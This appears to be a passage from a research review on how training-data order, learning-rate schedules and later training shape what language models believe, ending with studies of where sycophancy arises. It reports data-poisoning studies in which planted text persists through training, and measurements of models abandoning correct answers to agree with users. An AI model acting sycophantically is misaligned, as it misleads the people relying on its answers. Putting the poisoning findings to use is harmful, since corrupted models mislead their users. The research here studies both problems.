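Checkpoints are saved copies of the model from different points in training, and averaging them reduces noise without shrinking the steps. The benchmark scores don't follow the losses exactly. Sorting gained 0.6 points in the top row, where the loss showed the least benefit, so differences of that size may be partly noise. The best recipe combined sorting, averaging and a final learning rate about a third of the peak, and it beat ordinary shuffled training by 1.64 points.

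The very end can be a poor place for good data even apart from the size of the last steps. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, went back over the training data with the finished model to see which parts it predicted best. They explain the pattern mainly by how much each training step contributes to the final weights. With the usual training algorithm, AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at every step, this is

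contribution of step i = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

where η is the learning rate, λ sets the shrinkage and T is the last step. Take a hypothetical run of 100 steps in which ηλ is 0.01 for the first 70 and 0.0001 after that. Step 70 contributes about twice as much as step 1, which later shrinkage has worn down, and about 100 times as much as step 100. Early data loses more than the formula implies, because the rest of the model also changes after reading it.

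To test this, Bergsma and colleagues trained ten models with 610 million parameters, putting the same code-rich text in a different tenth of training for each. The learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The code helped most when it came before the drop, and the finished model also best predicted the training data it had seen at that point. *Straight to Zero* (2025) likewise suggests that the last phase may be the wrong place for the best data if the learning rate falls to zero.

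Changing only the learning rate schedule can reverse which order is better. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs that added a fixed amount of mathematics or code to web text. Introducing the special text early and mixing it with web text worked better when the rate fell throughout the added phase, while putting it all at the end worked better when the rate stayed constant. The best results came from keeping the rate high after the special text was introduced and lowering it only over the last 10% to 40% of the period containing that text. Similarly, in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), using curated text in the final 10% of training gave the best score of four runs when the learning rate fell late, but slightly hurt the model when the rate had been falling all along.

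An experiment that put reliable sources last under an ordinary learning-rate schedule might find no effect on trust simply because the model was barely learning by then.

The theory behind quality-last training also covers only one kind of unreliable source. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, analyse a simplified model whose error at the end of training is roughly

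error ≈ T^(−s) + η ∫ K(T − t) · σ²(t) / b(t) dt

The first term falls as training gets longer, at a rate set by s. The second adds up the harm from noise at each time t, where σ² is the noise in the data and b is the batch size. K is larger for recent data, so with a constant batch size, noisy text does the least harm early in training. A schedule based on this theory uses smaller batches when the good data arrives and larger ones at the end. It raised a 15-billion-parameter model's average score by 1.7 points over a standard schedule.

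But σ² stands for errors that average out to zero, like scattered misprints. The theory doesn't cover when to show a model coherent errors, like the lobby group's emissions figures, which don't average out.

### From easy to hard

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 models, most with 500 million parameters, on English web text ordered by six measures of difficulty. The measures were vocabulary variety, readability, document length, the number of tokens per word, how far the text can be compressed and how poorly an existing language model predicts it.

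They combined these measures with strict, paced and interleaved schedules. Linear pacing gives ten difficulty groups equal shares of training, while quadratic pacing gives the hardest group about a quarter. Some of the better combinations matched the shuffled model's best benchmark score much sooner:

| Schedule | Difficulty measure | Training steps saved |
|---|---|---|
| Strict sort | Length | 27.5% |
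| Quadratic pacing | Length | 29.8% |
| Linear pacing | Variety of vocabulary | 31.7% |
| Linear pacing | Compression | 39.5% |
| Interleaved | Compression | 41.7% |

The paper's summary gives savings of 18% to 45%, but the top of that range comes from runs that reached only 99.5% of the shuffled model's best score. With strict sorting, most of the advantage was gone by the end of training. The most lasting gain, up to 3.5%, came from using a curriculum as a warm-up before switching to shuffled text. Ordering text by how surprising it was helped early in training but hurt later, possibly because the most surprising text includes a lot of garbage.

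Some of these gains come from which text the model reads rather than the order it reads it in. Quadratic pacing changes the order, but it also shows the model more hard text overall. Zhang and colleagues tested for a related selection effect in three settings where the model peaked early. They trained a new model on only the text the first had read before its peak, in shuffled order. The new model beat the ordinary shuffled baseline but did worse than the one trained in order, so selection and order both contributed.

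They also kept the learning rate fixed, the condition under which Luo and colleagues found curricula most useful. The gains might be smaller with the falling rates that developers normally use. The eight benchmarks test common sense, language, reading and science, so a model could improve on all of them without becoming harder to mislead.

### Ordering by influence

Text that people find easy may not be easy for a model. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores documents using a model first trained on shuffled text. A document's score, called its influence, is the average similarity between its gradient and those of the other training documents. A high score means that learning from the document also tends to help with the others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between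 the gradients of definitions and questions.

The researchers trained 84 small models, each on the equivalent of about ten passes through a 10-million-word dataset. Half were Llama models and half were RoBERTa models, which learn by filling in missing words. The best curricula beat shuffling by 4.6 points for Llama and 12.4 for RoBERTa. The best RoBERTa curriculum discarded the less influential half of the documents on each pass, so its gain again came partly from selecting documents.

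Neither sorting direction was consistently better. If putting influential documents first and putting them last both help, the benefit may come from having similar documents in the same batch, as Schoenegger and colleagues suggest. An experiment that put reliable sources first or last would also group them together, so researchers could attribute a benefit to the order only if the two directions gave different results.

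Schoenegger and colleagues also tried ordering by source, from speech to children up to books. This raised RoBERTa's score by 11.8 points on one dataset, but source-based orders generally did worse than orders that covered the full dataset on every pass.

The influence scores depended heavily on the mix of sources. Speech addressed to children made up 54% of the documents in the main dataset but only 28% of the words. Because the score averages over documents, text resembling that speech scored highly, and the curriculum that discarded half the documents ended up with over 90% child-directed speech. On web data, such a score could favour a claim repeated on thousands of short pages over a correction that appears in a few long reports.

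### When difficulty stands in for source

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) changed only the order of the training documents. They trained Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, with the documents either shuffled or sorted by one of three scores: the age at which people typically learn the words, how common the words are, and how varied the verbs are. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the shuffled and verb-sorted data.

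To compare how training progressed, they took 14 measurements of each checkpoint's weights and fitted a statistical model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five phases. Models trained on text in different orders passed through the same phases, but they spent different amounts of time in each phase and read different text during it. This analysis used only the 14-million-parameter models, and some similarity between runs was likely because they fitted one set of five phases to all the runs.

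Training order affected stability in the small models. In models of up to 70 million parameters, shuffled training tended to have noisier gradients, meaning that the updates computed from different batches varied more. In models of up to 160 million, shuffling also led to a lopsided output layer late in training, a sign that a small model is reaching its limits. These differences had mostly faded at 410 million parameters, and the 1-billion-parameter runs gave no reason to expect them to return.

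Sorting the training data had uneven effects on ability. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one kind of question grammar by about 9 points on average, while sorting by word frequency cut accuracy on phrases such as "at most" and "more than" by about 14 points. In a 31-million-parameter model, sorting by verb variety gave an advantage on general benchmarks late in training, but reversing the order removed it.

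Elgaar and Amiri point out that their scores sort the corpus by source as well as by difficulty. Ordering by word frequency put much of the GitHub code and Stack Exchange text early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages late. GitHub code scores low because it contains few ordinary words, and it is also easy for models to predict. An apparent benefit of going from easy to hard could therefore come from training on code first.

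A small invented corpus shows how this happens. It has three forum posts, three news stories and three encyclopaedia entries, and the number after each is its average sentence length in words:

| Part of training | Sorted by sentence length | Sorted within each source |
|---|---|---|
| First third | Forum 9, forum 11, news 14 | Forum 9, news 14, encyclopaedia 19 |
| Middle third | Forum 16, news 17, encyclopaedia 19 | Forum 11, news 17, encyclopaedia 23 |
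| Last third | News 20, encyclopaedia 23, encyclopaedia 26 | Forum 16, news 20, encyclopaedia 26 |

The middle column is meant to order the text by difficulty, but it also leaves the encyclopaedia out of the first third and the forum out of the last. If the trained model's answers matched the encyclopaedia wherever the two sources disagreed, a researcher might conclude that training on short sentences before long ones makes a model better at distinguishing reliable sources. But the answers may have matched the encyclopaedia only because its text came later in training.

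The right-hand column shows a remedy that Elgaar and Amiri suggested but did not try. Each third of the column contains one text from each source. Sentences still get longer, but their average length rises from 14 words to about 21, instead of from 11 to 23. If the model still favoured the encyclopaedia as strongly, the order of the sources could not be the reason.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures truthfulness, uptake of misinformation or source discernment, and a search found no ordering experiments that do. A few studies come close. *Layer of Truth* (2025) varies the share of false documents in continued pretraining, but not their order, and checks whether the model comes to prefer the false version of a fact. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) show in *How do language models learn facts?* that changing the mix of invented biographies during training can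 speed up learning, but their experiments don't include sources that differ in reliability.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, did test whether a model can tell true claims from false ones. They showed it obvious truths and falsehoods, labelled as such, and then asked about common misconceptions and about claims that sound wrong but are true, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. Accuracy swung up and down between checkpoints of models trained on shuffled text. Choosing which text the model trained on next reduced similar swings on an arithmetic test, but they did not try this with the truth test.

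To test whether order affects trust, a researcher could invent several news outlets and write articles from them about invented people and places. Other documents, attributed to no outlet, would support the reliable outlets and contradict the unreliable ones. Three models would train on the same text, with the reliable outlets' articles first, last or mixed in with the rest. The unattributed documents would be spread evenly through training, so that each model got the same evidence at the same time. Different runs would swap which outlets were reliable, to rule out effects of style or subject.

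All three models would then read some neutral text, followed by new claims from every outlet in shuffled order and at the same learning rate. Nothing else in the data would confirm or contradict these claims. Without this common final stage, the outlets that came last might do better only because the model had read their claims most recently. The researcher would then ask about the new claims without naming an outlet and count how many the model repeated. Some hypothetical results show why both kinds of outlet matter:

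| Order | Repeated from reliable outlets | Repeated from unreliable outlets | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Reliable last, first possible result | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| Reliable last, second possible result | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |

In both possible results, the model learns more from reliable outlets than it did with mixed data. In the first result, it has only become more credulous, while in the second, its source discernment has doubled.

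Neither extreme order seems likely to help much. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that tags worked as well when evidence and new claims were mixed as when the evidence came first, though their model read the mixed data 20 times. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, models learned general patterns and then went through a long plateau before they could store facts about particular people. A model that read reliable outlets first, before the plateau ended, might therefore remember little of what they said.

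The experiment would need both constant and falling learning rates, to separate the effect of order from the effect of small updates at the end of training. It would also need several runs and checkpoints. On Wen and colleagues' arithmetic test, OLMo 3 32B's score fell from 81% to 0% and rose back to 82% within 40 billion tokens, so someone comparing single checkpoints could easily mistake such a swing for an effect of order.

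Model size is the main obstacle. In the Pythia family, the effect of reliability tags first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters, and one run of that size took Elgaar and Amiri about 5,700 GPU-hours. Testing three training orders at two learning-rate schedules would take about 34,000 GPU-hours, before repeats. Continuing the training of an existing model would take far less computation, but the model would already have learned to associate certain features of text with trustworthiness. *Gaperon* (2025) offers another possible starting point, a family of open French and English models whose developers planted fictional facts in the training data for later research on misinformation.

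The researcher could then test the same models with prompts in which a user attributes further new claims to each outlet. When Ahdritz and Kleiman gave Llama models two conflicting documents, the models trusted whichever came first considerably more, so the researcher would have to vary the order in the prompt as well as the order in training.

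## How later training overwrites or spares earlier beliefs

Training on reliable sources last could help a model only if later documents displace what it learned from earlier ones about the same facts. Researchers have tested this by tracking individual facts through training while other documents contradict them or crowd them out. These experiments test what a model stores in its weights and give little evidence about how it treats sources in a prompt.

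### The first version or the last

Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, generated biographies of at least 25,000 invented people, with 1,000 records of each person between 2000 and 2024. People changed employers over the years, so the records conflict. Zhao and Zhu trained some models on each person's records in date order and others on the same records shuffled. The models trained in date order could name the latest employer but had largely lost the earlier ones, even when every record stated its year. On each new pass through the data, they relearned the early years and then lost them again. The models trained on shuffled, dated records could name the employer for any year.

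So the last version wins when the versions arrive one after another. But the ordered models also gave up that version more easily. Zhao and Zhu fine-tuned each model on a new employer until it considered the new one more probable than the old, or on a fact about someone it had never read about. The table shows how many training steps this took for models trained on records without dates:

| Parameters | Changing a fact, ordered | Changing a fact, shuffled | New person, ordered | New person, shuffled |
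|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | 51 | 88 | 37 | 59 |
| 350 million | 50 | 116 | 31.5 | 65 |
| 682 million | 49 | 118 | 29 | 63.5 |

They derive an approximate law for the number of steps:

steps ≈ D / (η · A · ‖g‖)

D is the initial gap between the log-probabilities of the old and new answers, η is the learning rate, ‖g‖ is the size of the first gradient, and A is a constant fitted once for all the models. When the task was to change a fact, D was at least as large in the ordered models as in the shuffled ones, but the ordered models' gradients were 2.4 to 2.8 times larger. The old belief was therefore about as strong in the ordered models, but each training step changed them more.

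Ordinary pretraining mixes text from many years, and the resulting models often favour the older version of a fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that four open models gave to the old and new holders in 8,746 handovers of posts such as head of government and chief executive. Every model gave the higher probability to the old holder in 53% to 54% of cases. Often the model may not have learned the new name. But in 4% to 10% of the cases where it could produce that name, it favoured the new holder when the question gave a date and the old one when it didn't. Starting the prompt with a date recovered the new name in 61% to 81% of these cases, although the researchers had selected them partly by how the model responded to a date.

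Hossain and colleagues suspect that models give the older name because it appears more often in the training data, but they tested this only indirectly. Dates on the training documents can help models distinguish the versions, as *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) proposed for facts that change over time.

A later fact can also displace an earlier one without contradicting it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty unrelated invented facts, one after another. At the end, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts when each fact had been taught as a single repeated statement, and 46% when each had been taught in 24 varied forms.

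The survival of earlier facts depended on the form of the later ones. When the researchers varied the form of the earlier and later facts separately, facts followed by ten repeated statements survived in 8% to 9% of answers, and facts followed by ten varied sets survived in 44% to 48%, however the model had learned the original. Later text that only repeats one unrelated sentence could therefore overwrite a carefully documented truth.

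Even then, the models had not completely lost the earlier fact. In 54 cases where a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, a median of 69% of the original increase in the statement's log-probability remained. Testing a model only with questions can therefore make a suppressed belief look erased.

### A record of when the model learned something

A model that could distinguish its old beliefs from its new ones might favour either. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for a record of what was learned earlier or later in Llama 3.2 1B. They used aliases for 16,000 famous people, as in the random-tag experiments, and divided the people into six groups. They fine-tuned the model on question-answer pairs about each group in turn, with five passes per group. Then they recorded its activations while it processed a new kind of question,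 such as what an alias stood for.

When projected onto a suitable plane, the average activations for the six groups lay along a straight line in training order. Four runs with different aliases gave nearly parallel lines, which suggests that the direction existed before fine-tuning. Probes distinguished people in the first group from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people the probes had not been trained on. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart, especially the early ones.

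The researchers call this direction "recency", and repeating an earlier group at the end of training moved that group to the most recent position. But training on a group for 15 passes instead of 5 also moved it in that direction, so the trace partly reflects the amount of training. The trace also outlasted any difference in recency. After the six stages, the researchers trained the model for 30 more passes on all the groups mixed together, which did not reward keeping the groups apart. Probe accuracy for the first and last groups fell from over 90% to about 63%, still above the 50% expected by chance. With more natural aliases, such as "prickly cyan mouse", it fell from about 80% to about 60%. The researchers also matched the groups on the size and spread of their activations, and on the model's confidence, but neither accounted for the trace.

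The model can be trained to use this information. After a two-stage version of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model to name the stage an alias came from, and it was right for about 80% of aliases it had not seen in that fine-tuning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not claim that models use the trace when they answer ordinary questions. The groups also contained no contradictions, so the model never had to choose between an older and a newer belief.

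One result suggests that the trace would be a poor guide for choosing between two claims about the same person. That choice depends more on when each claim appeared in training than on when the person did, and the trace of a claim's timing is weaker. When every person appeared in both stages but with different questions, probes could tell which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed this signal completely.

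Hossain and colleagues come closer to showing a direction that affects such choices. They averaged the change in activations caused by including a date in the question, then added that average to the activations for undated questions. This recovered the newer office holder in 29% to 62% of conflicts, compared with 18% to 31% for a random change of the same size. But this direction concerns dates in the world, and in shuffled pretraining a document's date is unrelated to when the model trained on it.

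A researcher could test the training-order trace directly by teaching a model one employer for each person early in training and a different one later, then training it further to give the early answer for half of the people. If the model also switched to the early answer for the other half, it would have learned to choose by training order. Preferring early answers would protect the model from falsehoods planted late in training, but it would also block late corrections.

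### Repeated falsehoods after pretraining

In practice, a model has often learned a fact before it is trained on falsehoods that contradict it. *Layer of Truth* tests this case with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers paired well-established facts with plausible false alternatives, such as cheetah and tiger for the fastest animal. They wrote texts giving each version in the style of encyclopaedias, news, forums, social media and academic papers, then continued pretraining the models only on texts about 52 of the facts. The share of these texts that gave the false version ranged from 10% to 100%.

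| Share of texts that are false | Answers that match the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, and up to about 64% |

According to the paper's summary, even a 50% share flips over 55% of answers, but the detailed results give the lower figures in the table. Whatever the share, between a quarter and a third of answers matched neither version, so the model was swapping one answer for another rather than becoming less certain. At a 50% share, between a third and a half of answers therefore matched the true version. Earlier knowledge seems to have given the truth a modest advantage, which it did not have in models trained from scratch when coherent errors were equally common.

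Preferences often flipped suddenly after a long period without change. When all the texts were false, the shift became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps.

Mostly the same facts were overwritten at every model size and learning rate. Surprisingly, concrete, common facts shifted most, while specialised facts and dates held up better. For one of the least resistant facts, the models learned to say that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. The plausibility of the false alternative may matter more than how well known the fact is. A ball is the right answer for field hockey, and *Believe It or Not* found that a claim's initial plausibility best predicted whether a model would adopt it. The researchers did not separate these two factors.

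The false beliefs carried over only partly to Russian, where the models more often gave an answer that matched neither the true nor the false version. Copying activations from a clean model into one late layer restored the true answer in up to 57% of cases, but this worked less well the more strongly the model preferred the false answer.

The study trained the models repeatedly on text about a few dozen facts, with no other text to dilute the claims. The truth also always came first, in pretraining, so the study shows that later repetition can override earlier knowledge, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the same falsehoods had come first.

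### Why surprising text spreads further

Training on false statements also made the *Layer of Truth* models much worse at a common-sense test that did not cover those facts. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied how learning a single text affects a model's answers on other subjects. Their 1,320 short texts ranged from true statements to scrambled words, and each contained one of twelve keywords. After learning a text that linked joy to the colour vermilion, a model was more likely to call sand, polluted water and human skin vermilion.

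They measure the spread, which they call priming, as

priming = average of P(keyword after training) / P(keyword before training)

over unrelated sentences on the same theme, such as the colour of sand. Being a ratio, it can be large even when the keyword stays improbable, although the keyword did also turn up more often in what the models wrote. On other themes the effect was much weaker.

The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword had been in the original text. If the model had given it a probability above about 0.001 before training, there was little priming. Below that, priming grew as the probability fell. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Three exposures to a text, spread among other training data, were enough to produce it.

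One possible reason is that surprising text requires a larger total change in training, and some of that change may affect other sentences. To raise a word's probability from p to 50%, training has to increase its score, relative to the alternatives, by log((1 − p) / p). That is 2.2 for a word at 0.1 and 9.2 for a word at 0.0001. But if this were the whole explanation, priming should increase in step with memorisation of the text. It did in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues write that they still do not know the mechanism.

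Two methods reduced priming. The first, called "stepping stones", rewrites the text so that intermediate phrases lead up to the surprising word. For example, first describing the colour of joy as a bright red with some orange in it makes "vermilion" easier to predict. This cut priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models. The rewriting changed how surprising the keyword was but kept the claim, so the result is also good evidence that surprise causes priming. The second method discards the largest 8% of the changes to the model's parameters, and it cut priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96%.

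The model still memorised the text with both methods, so the methods limit a claim's spread without making the model doubt it. The synthetic document experiments showed that egregious claims, which are the most surprising, are the hardest to make a model believe. Yet their vocabulary is the most likely to leak into unrelated answers.

### Replay and correction

To keep a model from forgetting, developers often mix earlier data into later training, which they call replay. Zucchet and colleagues found that within a few hundred steps, fine-tuning on facts about new people wiped out much of what a model knew about earlier ones, and that replay partly prevented this. In *When to Review* (2026), spaced repetition of earlier material also greatly reduced forgetting in a Llama model. But forgetting is not always bad. *TiC-LM* (2025), which updated models month by month on web text, found that replaying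 old pages helped with mathematics but could hurt on fast-changing subjects such as the programming library PyTorch.

A falsehood that a model has learned can survive further training on unrelated text. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, then continued training on other text that did not mention the affected countries. In a small Qwen model, answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Llama 3.1 8B still asserted 11 of 12 false capitals and Gemma 2 9B asserted all 12, in one run each. In two smaller single runs, the models kept about half.

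The replayed text contained nothing about these capitals, so training on it provided no signal to change the models' answers. Training on the true statements restored all 12 correct capitals in Llama and Gemma, and the false ones did not return during further training on unrelated text.

A correct answer did not guarantee a correct decision, though. Tian and Rizoiu also had the models take part in a game with eight city cards, one of which shows the true capital and one the false. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among four of the cards. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers, and it can absorb one mistake. In one version of the experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones in the training data. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 1.5B then picked the correct card, across three runs:

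| Model | Correct card |
|---|---|
| Trained on falsehoods, before correction | 81.1% to 93.5% |
| Trained on falsehoods, then corrected | 6.5% to 17.1% |
| Trained on the truth, then given the same correction | 82.9% to 94.5% |

Picking a card at random would be right 12.5% of the time. The correction damaged the card play of the model trained on falsehoods but fixed its direct answers, and it then favoured the true capital in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons.

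The falsehood did not cause these decisions, since the corrected model picked the false capital in only 25 of 825 games. It answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was right, so it had mostly lost the ability to answer this type of question. Tian and Rizoiu attribute the loss to the earlier training on false statements, because the same correction did little harm to models that had learned the truth. But their evidence comes from three runs of one small model. Llama and Gemma also made poor decisions after correction, even when they had never seen the false statements, so the extra training may have caused the problem in those models.

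The damage was milder when the false statements had been added alongside the true ones. After correction, Qwen favoured the truth in 99% of comparisons and picked the correct card in 83% of games. Its preference for the truth was still much weaker than that of a model that had not been trained on false statements, and it used the false capital more readily when told to. The falsehood was now weaker than the truth but still present, like the forgotten facts that O'Neill and colleagues tracked.

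Some parts of a false story also outlast others. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. Police had charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires and taken lesser or other action against many more. After this training, 15 of 36 answers stated that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts, but only 7 of the 15 included the number 183. As training went on, that number nearly disappeared from answers about how many people had been charged, but the number of answers that were too high by enough to change a decision rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. A search for "183" would therefore have wrongly suggested that later training had removed the falsehood.

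### When planted text enters pretraining

None of these experiments tests the same falsehood at different points in pretraining. The closest ones test planted behaviours and memorised passages. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the amount of clean text a model had already been trained on made little difference to how readily it learned a planted behaviour, and further clean training did not remove the behaviour. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) likewise found little difference between inserting examples 10% and 50% of the way through a language model's training.

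*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) summarises *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) as showing that the effects of planted text, including changed beliefs, often persist through post-training. Graf and colleagues, by contrast, found that fine-tuning removed most of a planted preference for one company over another.

These results suggest that timing may matter less than one would expect from the invented biographies. But in the biographies, a newer version of the same fact replaced the old one, whereas clean text rarely contradicts a planted behaviour. A planted falsehood about a well-covered subject would be more like the biographies, because later documents would keep contradicting it.

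### Particular facts and general credulity

There is evidence that late data has more influence on what a model believes about particular facts, at least when the conflicting versions arrive in sequence and the later one is frequent enough. Zhao and Zhu show this by changing only the order. *Layer of Truth* adds that a late falsehood can override a truth from pretraining, while scores on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, mostly stayed stable. Those scores give no clear sign that the order of training changes how readily a model believes claims in general.

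There is no direct evidence for the second claim, but Zhao and Zhu's results on new people come closest. Models trained in date order learned facts about entirely unfamiliar people in about half as many steps, so training order affected how fast they learned new claims of any kind. This resembles credulity during training. But Zhao and Zhu trained each model until it accepted the new fact, so they measured learning speed rather than willingness to accept a claim. They also did not vary the source or test claims in a prompt. By contrast, *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) found that long early training on one kind of text can make small models worse at learning another.

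Later training can make a model more credulous about its prompt. After reinforcement learning, the model that Sutradhar and Roger trained to believe tagged statements also believed new false facts written as news articles and policy documents. They varied how many facts the model trained on, not their order, so this is an effect of content. The timing of training data can also affect general behaviour. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), base models were safest under standard sampling when safety training began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, although refusing harmful requests is different from doubting false claims.

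Order might affect source discernment by another route, through what a model learns from labels. Zhao and Zhu explain why models trained in date order ignored the years on the records. The most that a year can reduce the loss is

value of the year = I(employer; year | person)

This is the conditional mutual information, or how much the year reveals about the employer once the model knows the person. It depends on which records the model reads close together. Suppose someone spent ten years at one company and ten at another. In shuffled records, the year provides one bit of information because it identifies which of two equally common employers is correct. In date order, nearly all nearby records name the same employer, so the year adds almost no information.

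The same reasoning should apply to the name of a news outlet. If a developer trains a model on all of one outlet's articles and then on all of another's, the name rarely helps to choose between conflicting claims, so training does little to teach the model what the name means. Mixing the outlets would make their names useful throughout training. Putting the reliable sources last instead could leave a model with more true beliefs but less able to identify which sources they came from, though no one has tested this.

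## Where sycophancy and deference to sources arise in training

The stage of training at which a model learns to go along with others partly determines whether labels or data order could make it harder to mislead. Changing the pretraining documents might reduce this tendency if it comes from pretraining, but might do little if it comes from later training on conversations. Most of the evidence concerns sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards what the user believes or wants. Less is known about source deference, which means adopting an answer because a named source endorses it. The studies below test how models respond to claims in a prompt, and most compare checkpoints from different stages of training.

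### The case against human preferences

The earlier view was that models learn sycophancy from people, who prefer answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

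To look for a cause of sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which response people preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful responses. The researchers concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause.

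Testing finished assistants could not show whether the models were already sycophantic before preference training. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor reduced this tendency, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence that preference training amplifies sycophancy as mostly observational.

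Newer work also finds that people only weakly prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user was right. In the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in a second dataset and 1.5 in a third, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. When the user made an invalid moral claim, the gap was 23.4 points in one dataset and −2.3 in another. Preference data can therefore reward flattery, but whether it does depends on who compares the responses and what they are asked to judge.

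### Sycophancy at each checkpoint

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests on checkpoints of three open models. SycEval disputes a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions and counts how often the model abandons a correct one. The Perez test describes a user's background and beliefs, then asks for the model's opinion on a matter such as politics. ELEPHANT scores advice for habits such as validating the user or accepting a doubtful premise. The figures are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic:

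| Test | Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
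| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of its score after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause.

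The 92% figure somewhat overstates the support for this conclusion, because a model that ignored the user would still score 50% on the Perez test. Counting only the excess over 50%, OLMo 3 had reached 68% of its final sycophancy on that test by the end of supervised fine-tuning. But most of the later rise came from the final reinforcement learning stage, which followed preference training.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that corresponded to agreeing with the user, then measured how strongly the training examples activated it. In two of the three model families, examples for supervised fine-tuning and for preference training activated it about equally on average. In every family, the four datasets that activated it most were for supervised fine-tuning, which used 7 to 43 times as many examples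 as preference training.

However, other models had written many of the fine-tuning examples, and those models had been through preference training. Human preferences could therefore have influenced the examples indirectly.

### Preference pairs that look neutral

The amount of sycophantic text in a training stage may also be a poor guide to how much the stage affects a model's sycophancy. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that preference pairs with almost no visible sycophancy had a large effect. In about half of OLMo 3's pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model was about 22 times as likely as the smaller one to abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

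Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on these Qwen pairs alone, and then on the same kind of pairs with the two models' roles swapped. The table shows how often each model gave up a correct answer:

| Model | The user only objects | The user also names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| OLMo 3 after its official preference training | 31.6% | 96.7% |
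| OLMo 3 trained on the Qwen pairs | 38.1% | 98.7% |
| OLMo 3 trained on the swapped pairs | 0.6% | 81.7% |
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 11.4% | 71.4% |
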